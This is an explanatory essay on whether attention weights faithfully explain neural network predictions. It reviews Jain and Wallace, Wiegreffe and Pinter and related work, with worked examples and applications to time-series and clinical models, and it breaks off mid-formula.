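# Attention weights as explanations, and how to read them in temporal models

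## How attention weights arise and what explaining a prediction means

Attention is a component of many neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences, patient records or sensor readings. For each prediction, it gives every part of the input an attention weight. The weights are non-negative, add up to one, and are easy to display as a heatmap in which each word or hour is shaded by its weight. Researchers often present that heatmap as the reason for the prediction. This practice has been in dispute since Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights do not explain predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that they sometimes can.

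Jain and Wallace open with a film review that a network classes as negative. A heatmap of its attention weights highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time", and a reader might conclude that this word caused the classification. Similar figures are common for data ordered in time. Rizal and Kim (2026), in *Interpretable non-invasive glucose monitoring*, estimated blood glucose in 23 people from an optical recording of the pulse. They plotted the attention weights as red dots over one representative stretch of the recording. The heaviest dots fell on the falling edge of the pulse and the small notch after it, a region that stiffening arteries are known to alter, and Rizal and Kim took this as confirmation that the network had learned real physiology. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer*, used attention to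 show which earlier events in a hospital stay their model "relied on most" when tracking each blood measurement.

*Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs* (Das, Adams and colleagues, 2026), a survey of recurrent networks for sensor data, describes a design as seriously limited, especially for clinical forecasting, if it offers no way to trace a prediction back to particular past events. Attention is appealing because it seems to offer a way to do this without extra work.

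Researchers have read attention weights as measures of importance since the mechanism was first proposed. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced attention so that a translation network would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed-length vector. They plotted the weights to see which source words counted as more important for each translated word. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, call each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". But the network computes these feature vectors from the input, and much of the dispute depends on the difference between the two.

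### From input to prediction

The networks in the two 2019 papers take a sequence of tokens as input. Tokens are the units over which the network spreads its attention, such as the words in a review. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, which has 300 numbers in most of Jain and Wallace's experiments. For sensor data, a linear layer or a set of filters produces the vectors instead.

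An encoder then turns the embeddings into hidden states, one vector per position. In both papers the main encoder is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network). An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes the sequence one position at a time and carries a running state forward. The bidirectional version makes one pass from each end and joins the two results, so the hidden state at "waste" may contain information from any other word in the review. Bahdanau and colleagues designed each word's vector to summarise the words before and after it. Their only reason for expecting it to focus on the word's own neighbourhood was that recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs best.

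Next comes a score for each position. The network compares the hidden state hₜ with a query q, a vector that stands for what the prediction needs. In question answering the query is the encoded question; in translation it is the state of the network just before it produces the next word. Two formulas are standard. Additive attention, from Bahdanau and colleagues, is

score(hₜ, q) = vᵀ tanh(W₁hₜ + W₂q)

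where training sets the vector v and the matrices W₁ and W₂. Scaled dot-product attention, from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, is

score(hₜ, q) = (hₜ · q) / √m

where m is the length of the two vectors. The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the entries of both vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance m, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large push the next step into a region where gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Dividing by √64 brings the typical size back to 1.

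That next step is the softmax, which turns scores eₜ into weights αₜ:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds the results to get one vector, c = Σₜ αₜhₜ. A final layer turns c into the output, ŷ = σ(θ · c), where θ is another set of learned numbers and σ converts the result into a probability.

If three time steps have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If we simplify each hidden state to a single number, say 1, 2 and 4, and set θ to 1, the weighted average is about 1.51 and the predicted probability is about 0.82. A heatmap of the weights would show the first step as dark, the second as paler and the third as nearly white.

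The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 give the same weights as scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a step can lose weight just because another step's score went up. The scoring formula also limits how much the weights can differ. Rizal and Kim use no query, and their published formula ends in a tanh, which keeps every score between −1 and 1. Under that formula, the largest weight is at most e², or about 7.4, times the smallest, however much the plotted dots appear to differ.

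### One layer or many

The 2019 networks have one attention layer, and everything the encoder computes must pass through it to reach the output. Each classification has a single row of weights, one per word, so nobody has to choose which weights to plot.

Transformers, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced, are more complicated. They drop the recurrent encoder and let positions exchange information through attention. Every position supplies its own query, so the weights form a square table instead of a single row. The network also computes a key from each position, which it compares with the query to get the score, and a separate value vector, which the weight multiplies. It does all this several times in parallel, in what are called heads, and then again in the next layer. The original transformer had six encoder layers with eight heads each. For an input of 24 hourly tokens, that encoder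 alone would produce 27,648 attention weights.

Anyone presenting attention weights therefore has to choose what to show. In *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026) study a model that forecasts electricity demand in Panama. One vector summarising the past week queries 24 tokens, one for each hour of the next day, and they average the heads into a single profile of 24 numbers. Xu and colleagues illustrate their kidney model with a patient whose 13-day stay contained 475 recorded events. A full table of weights between these events has more than 225,000 entries for each head in each layer. Their diagram of the first week shows only the links with a weight above 0.001.

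Stacking layers also changes what a weight means. From the second layer on, the vector at position 5 already blends information from many positions, so a large weight on it is a weight on that blend rather than on the input at position 5 alone. Each layer also adds its input back to its output through a residual connection, which attention weights don't describe. In both respects, the single-layer networks of 2019 were an easier test of the heatmap reading than a transformer would be, although their recurrent encoder also blends positions a great deal. Vaswani and colleagues offered more interpretable models only as a possible side benefit.

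### What a weight belongs to in a time series

Text is already divided into words, but designers have to choose how to divide a time series into tokens. Liang, Zhu and Sun (2025) sort forecasting transformers by this choice in *Why Attention Fails*. Informer and Autoformer make each time step a token, PatchTST uses patches (runs of consecutive time steps), and iTransformer turns each variable's whole history into one token.

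Suppose ten sensors on a machine each report once an hour for a week. If each token is a time step, there are 168 tokens, and the weight on Tuesday at 15:00 covers all ten readings from that hour. A heatmap of the weights therefore shows which hours received the most weight, but can't show which sensor it was for.

When a model divides a series into patches, each attention weight applies to a stretch of time. *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022) introduces PatchTST, which handles each variable separately and cuts it into patches of length P, starting a new one every S steps. A series of length L then gives ⌊(L − P)/S⌋ + 2 tokens. For one of the sensors above, patches of 24 hours that start every 12 hours make 14 tokens. Most hours fall inside two patches, so no single weight belongs to Tuesday at 15:00. PatchTST shortens the sequence so that the model can take in a longer history with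 the same amount of computation.

With whole-variable tokens, an attention weight identifies the variable but not the time, the reverse of time-step tokens. There are ten tokens, one per sensor, and a large weight on the temperature sensor covers its entire week, so it doesn't show whether the temperature mattered on Monday or on Sunday.

Hospital records can be divided into finer tokens. Xu and colleagues treat each recorded event as a token, whether it is a diagnosis, a drug, or a laboratory value sorted into one of several ranges. Each attention weight then applies to one kind of event at one time, which is about as close as a token gets to an entry a doctor would recognise.

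Even when attention weights are assigned to time steps, the axis labels can mislead. In Akamatsu and Yamanaka's forecaster, the token for 18:00 holds twelve weather values and three calendar entries for that hour but no demand figure, so a high weight at 18:00 applies only to weather and calendar data. In Rizal and Kim's network, filters and a pooling step condense the pulse recording before a recurrent layer processes it, so each red dot drawn on the raw waveform marks a summary of the signal up to about that point.

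### Faithful, plausible, and how to measure importance

People who argue over whether attention explains a prediction often mean different things by "explain". An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its prediction. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jain and Wallace asked about faithfulness, that is, whether the weights indicate why the model made its prediction.

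The glucose study shows how much the two can differ. Its heatmap is plausible because the dots sit where vascular physiology suggests they should. The network also received each person's age, sex, height, weight and heart rate through a separate branch, and the heatmap's agreement with physiology can't rule out that the network drew its estimates mostly from those. The dots would still appear somewhere on the waveform, because the weights must sum to one.

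A faithfulness check has to change the model or its inputs. *Understanding cell fate decisions with temporal attention*, a study of video sequences of cells treated with the drug cisplatin, states that for time-ordered data, the frames with high attention must be the ones the model relies on. The study tests this by masking more and more of the high-attention frames and comparing the loss of accuracy with the loss from masking low-attention or random frames.

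Checks of this sort depend on a measure of feature importance, a score for how much one input affects the prediction. Attention weights are not by definition such scores, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a review of clinical systems, describes confusing the two as common in clinical AI. Researchers usually get a score in one of two ways. The gradient method measures how fast the output changes when an input changes very slightly; Jain and Wallace hold the attention weights fixed while they do this. Leave-one-out removes one input, runs the model again and records how far the prediction moves. This is harder with a time series than with text, because removing an hour leaves a gap. Researchers may fill the gap with an average, as Akamatsu and Yamanaka did when they tested how sensitive their attention profile was to the weather.

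The earlier toy example shows that these measures can disagree even in a tiny network. Dropping the first time step while leaving the other two hidden states unchanged raises the probability from 0.82 to 0.93. Dropping only the second lowers it to 0.80, and dropping only the third lowers it to 0.78. Leave-one-out therefore ranks the third step above the second, although the third has a much smaller attention weight. The gradient with respect to the hidden states must give the same order as attention, because with the weights held fixed each hidden state affects the output only in proportion to its weight. In a real network the gradient continues back through the encoder to the raw inputs, where its order can differ from that of attention. Jain and Wallace did not treat either gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth.

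Three statistics recur in this literature. Total variation distance (TVD) compares two predictions. It is half the summed absolute difference between the two output distributions, which for a yes-or-no prediction equals the change in probability (0.11 when the first toy step is removed). Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two sets of attention weights by measuring how far each lies from their average. It runs from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that put weight on no common position. Reversing the toy weights, so that the last step gets 0.67 and the first 0.09, gives a JSD of about 0.25. Kendall's rank correlation compares two orderings. It takes the number of pairs that both put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. In the toy example, attention and leave-one-out agree on two pairs and disagree on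 one, so the correlation is 0.33. Because every pair counts equally, differences in how the two orderings rank hundreds of irrelevant words in a long document can lower the correlation, a weakness that Jain and Wallace acknowledged in their own use of it.

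## Jain and Wallace's case that attention weights do not explain predictions

Jain and Wallace argue that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each input matters, such as gradients and leave-one-out. Replacing them with very different weights should also change the prediction. If it doesn't, a reader has no more reason to accept the original heatmap as an explanation than one made from the new weights.

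The network gives the film review whose heatmap highlights "waste" a 0.01 probability of being positive. Jain and Wallace found other weights that highlight "was" and also give 0.01, but the two words can't both be the main reason for the prediction. For this review, the original weights also agree only weakly with the gradients (a Kendall correlation of 0.29), and randomly shuffling them typically changes the prediction by just 0.006.

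Jain and Wallace tested whether this review was typical. They concluded that it largely was for networks with recurrent encoders, and warned against building "just-so stories" on heatmaps. The warning also applied to Wallace's own earlier work, which had presented a supervised form of attention as interpretable.

### The networks and the texts

Jain and Wallace's evidence all dates from 2019 and comes from text. Their main network has a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM) encoder. For contrast, they also trained networks with an averaging encoder, which passes each word's embedding separately through one learned layer, so the vector at "waste" depends only on that word. They also tried a convolutional encoder, which falls between the two. Additive and scaled dot-product scoring gave broadly similar results, and the figures below are for additive scoring.

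The texts range from single sentences to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. Some tasks are binary classifications, such as telling baseball posts from hockey posts in the 20 Newsgroups collection. Others require the network to answer a question about a passage or judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the average Kendall correlation between attention weights and each measure of importance. A pair of figures gives the lowest and highest averages across the predicted classes or, for bAbI, across its three tasks.

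| Dataset and task | Average length (tokens) | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, sentiment of a sentence | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB, sentiment of a film review | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets, adverse drug reaction or not | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
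| AG News, world or business | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes, discharge summaries | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anemia (chronic or acute), discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN, questions about news articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, three question-answering tasks | 8, 67 and 421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI, inference between sentences | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

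### Do the weights agree with other measures?

To get these figures, Jain and Wallace scored every word in each test text by its gradient and by leave-one-out, then computed Kendall's correlation between each set of scores and the attention weights.

A word can affect the output through the hidden states that the network averages and through the weights it uses to average them. Jain and Wallace disconnect the gradient at the attention layer, so their gradient score measures only the first effect. They do this because a heatmap shows one particular set of weights, and they want to measure how much the output would change if a word changed slightly while those weights stayed fixed. The score ignores any influence a word has by changing the attention weights. Leave-one-out scores include that influence, because the network recomputes its weights after each deletion, and they gave comparable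 results. The low correlations therefore don't depend on disconnecting the gradient.

Ignoring ties, the BiLSTM's correlation of 0.37 on IMDB means that attention and the gradient rank just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. On 20 Newsgroups, a correlation of 0.08 means they agree on 54% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The averaging encoder's 0.65 means they agree on more than four fifths of pairs. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's correlations are lower because any word in the text may influence each of its hidden states, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

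Some of the disagreement may be noise from the order of unimportant words, which Kendall's correlation counts in full. Jain and Wallace offer two replies. First, noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out, yet in the BiLSTM those two measures agree with each other better than attention agrees with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except on SNLI. Second, noise should lower the averaging encoder's correlations too.

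The first reply is stronger than the second. If two separate measures agree on how to order the unimportant words, that order can't be all noise. The averaging encoder is a less informative comparison because its architecture, unlike a BiLSTM's, partly builds in the correlation. Each word reaches the averaging encoder's output only through its own hidden state, so with the attention weights held fixed, words with tiny weights tend to get tiny gradients. The many unimportant words therefore end up in roughly the same order by gradient as by attention.

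Later work suggests that the choice of statistic mattered a good deal. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, call Kendall's correlation misleading here and use Pearson's instead, which compares the values themselves, so a few heavily weighted words largely determine the result. On their own LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 for IMDB and 0.72 for 20 Newsgroups, the dataset on which Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) also reports consistently higher agreement between importance methods with Pearson's correlation than with Kendall's. The networks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but attention and gradients probably agree on the heaviest words more often than the table suggests, a possibility Jain and Wallace had left open. Mohankumar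 and colleagues still found weak agreement on some datasets, with Pearson correlations of only 0.16 on the second bAbI task and 0.19 on a set of paired questions from Quora.

### Would different weights give a different prediction?

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace change only the attention weights and keep the hidden states and output layer fixed. In the simpler of two experiments, they shuffle the weights among the words 100 times and take the median change in the prediction. If the heatmap identified the words responsible, moving a large weight from "waste" to an arbitrary word should change the prediction. For many texts, shuffling had little effect on the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight.

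The other experiment looks for trouble deliberately. For each text, an optimiser searches for k alternative sets of weights, written α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵏ⁾, that lie as far as possible from the learned weights α̂ while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. It maximises

Σᵢ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α̂) + 1/(k(k − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ JSD(α⁽ⁱ⁾, α⁽ʲ⁾)

subject to TVD(ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾, ŷ) ≤ ε for every i, where ŷ is the original prediction and ŷ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction under the i-th alternative.

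The first sum pushes each alternative away from the learned weights, and the second pushes the alternatives away from one another, so that the search doesn't return k copies of the same weights. The tolerance ε is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers, so small shifts across them add up. Jain and Wallace implement the constraint as a heavy penalty for exceeding the tolerance. For each text, they then report the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

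For many texts, the search found attention weights that fell almost entirely on different words from the original weights but gave practically the same prediction. The JSD between the two sets of weights came close to its maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace found only a weak tendency for sharply peaked heatmaps to be harder to replace.

Individual examples need careful interpretation, however. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, retells one from the bAbI tasks. In one sentence of the passage John travels to the garden, in another Sandra does, and the question is where Sandra is. The learned weights are higher on "garden" in Sandra's sentence. Replacing them with adversarial weights that are higher on "garden" in John's sentence changes the output by only 0.003. Chaszczewicz treats John's destination as irrelevant to the question, which is true for a human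 reader, but a network that only has to output "garden" could take the word from either sentence.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge one clear exception to the general pattern, in the Diabetes task, where the network reads a discharge summary and predicts whether it carries the billing code for diabetes. When the network predicts that the patient has diabetes, shuffling the weights changes the prediction a lot, and the search can't find very different weights that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace attribute this to a few words that almost guarantee the diagnosis. If the weights move off those words, the predicted probability drops. Summaries classed as negative behave like the other datasets, presumably because no particular word shows that a patient doesn't have diabetes. The exception matters to clinical users because a positive prediction is often the one that needs explaining.

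### Why alternatives are easy to find

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this result. Before the final squashing function, the network's output is a single score, the attention-weighted average of what each hidden state would contribute on its own. Suppose that three hidden states contribute 2, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The prediction is identical, even though the darkest position on the heatmap moves from the first to the second. The JSD between the two sets of weights is about 0.31, nearly half the maximum.

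The same holds for longer inputs. A text with T positions has T weights, which must sum to one and produce the same score. These two equations leave a family of equivalent weightings with T − 2 dimensions, or 177 for an IMDB review of average length. (If every position contributes the same amount, the second equation adds no constraint and the family has T − 1 dimensions.) The weights must also stay non-negative, but a softmax never produces an exact zero, so they can always change at least slightly in each of these directions.

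Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove a more general version for transformers. They require the whole output vector of an attention head to stay the same, which is stricter than preserving one score. If the value vectors have d dimensions, the weights over T tokens can still vary in at least T − d − 1 dimensions. Setting d to 1 gives T − 2 again. In the language model BERT, each head has 64-dimensional value vectors, so even texts slightly longer than 64 tokens have infinitely many equivalent weightings.

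How different the alternatives can be depends on the contributions, not just on the number of dimensions. If the three contributions are changed to 3, 0 and 0 and the starting weights are still 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 2.4. Any weighting that preserves this score must keep 0.8 on the first position, so only the remaining 0.2 can shift between the other two. There is still one dimension of freedom, but the JSD can't exceed about 0.04. This is much like a positive Diabetes case, where the weights on a few decisive words can't change much without changing the prediction. Very different alternatives are possible only when several positions contribute similar amounts.

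When there are several such positions, it isn't obvious that the alternative heatmap is misleading. In the first example, both highlighted positions support the prediction. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their search may be finding a second valid explanation, and that some people would accept a heatmap that shows one sufficient reason out of several. They think a model should then highlight all of them. Weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 would do that and also give 1.8, but nothing in training favours them over 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

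The tolerance leaves the score further room to move, particularly for confident predictions. The film review's probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6. A tolerance of 0.01 allows any probability up to 0.02, and therefore any score below about −3.9. For a prediction of 0.5, the same tolerance lets the score move by only 0.04 in either direction. This made the review an easy case, and it makes a median change of 0.006 from shuffling less surprising. The change in score would be a fairer measure for confident predictions.

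The LSTM encoder also contributes to the insensitivity that Jain and Wallace found. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how closely its hidden states point in the same direction, using the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all. It was between 0.43 and 0.77 across their datasets, well above what randomly oriented vectors would give. If the hidden states are nearly alike, every weighted average of them is nearly the same, and the weights hardly matter. They then trained an LSTM with a penalty for this similarity. Its accuracy was comparable on most datasets, and shuffling its attention weights changed the output significantly. At least part of the insensitivity is therefore a property of ordinary LSTM encoders, which designers can alter.

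Another objection, from Wiegreffe and Pinter, is that Jain and Wallace detach the attention weights from the parameters that compute them when constructing adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace concede that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce these alternatives.

### Removing weights instead of replacing them

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, published independently the same year, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested attention by removing weights. They asked whether attention correctly ranks the hidden states it is applied to, whatever those states contain. This was a deliberately lower standard than Jain and Wallace's, because it did not require attention to identify the important words.

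They set chosen weights to zero, rescale the rest to sum to one, and rerun the final layer. In the three-step example from the previous section, zeroing the first weight and rescaling changes the weights from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. Without the rescaling, the averaged vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training, and we might learn little from the network's output about how it normally behaves.

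Serrano and Smith trained 24 networks to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, or to predict the ratings of film, product and business reviews. Half of the networks attend directly to words. The others first combine the words of each sentence, then attend to the sentences in a final layer, which is the layer Serrano and Smith tested. Within each half, some networks have a recurrent encoder that covers the whole text, some have a convolutional encoder that covers only two neighbours on either side, and some have no encoder.

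Serrano and Smith first compared removing the hidden state with the highest weight to removing another at random. Removing the top one nearly always had the larger effect on the output, and where it didn't, the two weights tended to be close, which is a point in favour of attention. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the top weight was larger by 0.4. In the recurrent networks that attend to sentences, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. In only about 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing a random one did not. These networks usually weigh ten sentences or fewer, so Serrano and Smith had expected removing the top one to change the decision more often. Redundancy is a likely reason, since a question about sport may contain several sentences that each make the topic clear.

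To deal with redundancy, they removed hidden states one after another from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should get there quickly. They compared four:

- a random order
- attention weights, from highest to lowest
- the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight
- that gradient multiplied by the weight

Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order, but it clearly did worse than both rankings that used gradients. In 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

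A likely reason is that attention weights have no sign. A large weight can fall on a hidden state that counts against the network's decision, and removing that state makes the decision firmer. The gradient distinguishes states that support the decision from states that oppose it. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, give an example from sentiment analysis in which two attention-based heatmaps rank "popular" as the most important word, while every other method they tried disagrees. All the methods pick out "questionable" as highly significant, but only two, neither based on attention, show that it counts against a positive verdict. Lopardo and colleagues also derive the gradient explanation for a one-layer attention network and show that it differs from the attention weights.

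The encoder made a large difference here as well. In recurrent networks that attend to words, changing the decision often required removing a large share of the text, including many words with tiny weights. Networks with convolutional encoders changed their decisions much sooner, and networks without an encoder sooner still. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient ranking, or better. Jain and Wallace found the same pattern with their averaging encoder, using quite different tests, which probably makes it the most secure result of the two studies. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance and that people shouldn't rely on it to justify a decision, which is a milder verdict than the title *Attention is not Explanation*.

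Their method also has limits. It counts a hidden state as important only if the state supports the predicted class, and it suits tasks with few possible answers. In translation, almost any change might alter the chosen word, so a changed decision would reveal little about a state's importance.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Jain and Wallace do not treat gradients and leave-one-out scores as ground truth, and they admit that how high a correlation "should" be before attention counts as an explanation is subjective. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits them with introducing this kind of test, which it calls "agreement as evaluation". *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) rejects the test because importance methods often fail to correlate with one another, particularly in transformers, so it is hard to see why attention should have to correlate with them. This objection is stronger for tests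 on transformers than for the original experiments, because in Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs the gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

Jain and Wallace also tested only a few kinds of attention, mostly on top of recurrent encoders. They left out translation and other tasks that produce a sequence. They suggested that attention might be more transparent if it selected a small subset of the input. Serrano and Smith didn't test multi-head attention or scaled dot-product scoring. Neither study used a time series.

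*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeats the tests on free-text hospital notes, the closest this group of experiments comes to patient records. The networks predicted outcomes such as readmission within 30 days and death within a year. Kendall correlations between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for a simple projection encoder. Alternative weights left most predictions unchanged with all three types of encoder.

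In a new experiment in that study, Jain and colleagues replaced the learned weights with weights derived from a simple logistic regression on word counts, which gives each word a fixed strength wherever it appears. They did this after training, so the network could not adapt. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, fell from 0.71 to 0.69 for readmission and from 0.83 to 0.80 for death within a year. An LSTM with no attention scored 0.63 and 0.74. Attention therefore helped these networks, but much of the benefit remained after the weights changed considerably. This is a gentler test than shuffling, since the logistic regression had already learned which words predict the outcome, so it doesn't show that the networks would perform as well with arbitrary weights. The loss was also larger on some tasks, such as identifying which of 25 conditions a patient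 had, where the area fell from 0.86 to 0.81.

Some more recent evidence comes from large language models. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four models. This raised the attention on those tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models. They showed early signs of getting worse in the larger LLaMA, and in OPT gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through what their hidden states contain, not through how much attention they receive. However, the intervention was mild, raising the average weight in OPT from 0.0113 to 0.0131. Dangal and Shakya also confirmed the increase only for tokens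 five positions away, but measured its effect on predictions at distances of 40 to 90.

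## Wiegreffe and Pinter's case that attention weights can sometimes explain

Wiegreffe and Pinter are convinced by Jain and Wallace's evidence that attention weights correlate weakly with other importance measures. But they argue that Jain and Wallace's adversarial search, which found very different weights that give almost the same prediction, doesn't show that the learned weights explain nothing. They propose four tests that researchers can run on their own models.

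### Two objections to swapping the weights

One objection is that Jain and Wallace replace the attention weights directly instead of having the network compute them. The layer that computes the weights is trained together with the encoder and the output layer, so each part depends on the others. Attention looked like an explanation because training led the network to put weight on those particular words, and Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that replacing the weights breaks this connection. Jain and Wallace also search for alternative weights separately for each text, so their search doesn't show that any single trained network could produce all of them.

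The other objection is that a prediction can have more than one explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter write that people use attention as "an explanation; not the explanation", so finding a second set of weights doesn't make the first one false. They also think the second set is unsurprising, since many weightings of a long review lead to the same score. On the CNN news questions, where there are many possible answers, shuffling the weights disturbed the predictions considerably more.

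Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who came from opposite sides of the debate, summarise Jain and Wallace's response in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Jain and Wallace agreed that researchers should evaluate the whole attention model rather than a heatmap, but asked why researchers then print heatmaps for a few examples. They also agreed that a prediction can have several valid causes, but asked whether attention shows which of them the network used.

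The objection about detached weights seems the weaker of the two. Changing one part of a system while holding the rest fixed is an ordinary way to find out what that part does, even if the system would never make the change itself. The objection can also be turned against attention, because if the weights mean little apart from the rest of the network, a heatmap that shows only the weights may not explain much either. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a philosophical argument by Grimsley and colleagues that starts from almost the same premise. Because nobody can isolate the attention layer's effect from the rest of the model, Grimsley and colleagues conclude that attention weights alone can't be a causal explanation of the model's behaviour.

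The objection to searching for different weights one text at a time is easier to defend, because it leads to an experiment in which a whole network is trained to have different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter ran this experiment after two simpler checks.

### Does the task need attention?

Wiegreffe and Pinter used six of Jain and Wallace's binary classification datasets and the same kind of network, a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the network finds.

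Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest check is to train a second network with attention weights fixed at the same value for every position. If it performs as well as the original, the task doesn't need attention, and they argue that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". With uniform weights, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It barely changed on the other three datasets, going from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

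On 20 Newsgroups, Jain and Wallace found almost no agreement between attention and gradients. But with uniform attention weights, the network classifies only about three fewer of the 334 test texts correctly. Their most striking correlation therefore came from a task where attention hardly matters.

However, this check trains a new network, so it tests only whether the task requires attention, not whether the original network relies on it. A network may rely heavily on its attention layer even for a task that another network can do without one.

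Text classification may also be a poor task for settling this dispute. Bibal and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues in which altering the learned weights greatly reduced performance on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, both of which involve a second sequence. The weights mattered much less when the task was to classify a single text. For this reason, Bastings and Filippova (2020) warn in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that findings from text classification may not carry over to tasks where attention is crucial.

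### How much do heatmaps vary between training runs?

Jain and Wallace reported how far their adversarial weights lay from the learned ones, but not how much learned weights vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured that baseline by training eight more networks that differed from the original only in their random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values.

The heatmaps changed surprisingly little from one seed to the next on SST, but on Diabetes they varied a lot for discharge summaries classed as negative. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the very different adversarial weights for those summaries are less impressive than they seemed, since ordinary retraining also produces quite different weights.

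But this variation between seeds could equally count against attention. If training had started from other random numbers, a doctor looking at the heatmap for a negative summary would have seen different words highlighted. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that high variation can be read this way.

Which reading is right depends on whether networks that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the view that they do the "model assumption", one of three they identify behind existing tests of faithfulness. Under this assumption, the networks' heatmaps should match, and a mismatch means that the heatmaps aren't faithful. Without it, heatmaps that differ may each be accurate for their own network. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the 2019 dispute partly to this assumption. Wiegreffe and Pinter compare whole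 models, while Jain and Wallace compare different explanations of a single prediction, an approach that relies on a separate assumption that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning.

### Training a network to have different weights

For their main experiment, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial network, a, to copy the predictions of the original network, b, while moving its attention weights away from b's. For each text, training tries to minimise

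TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ∥ α_b)

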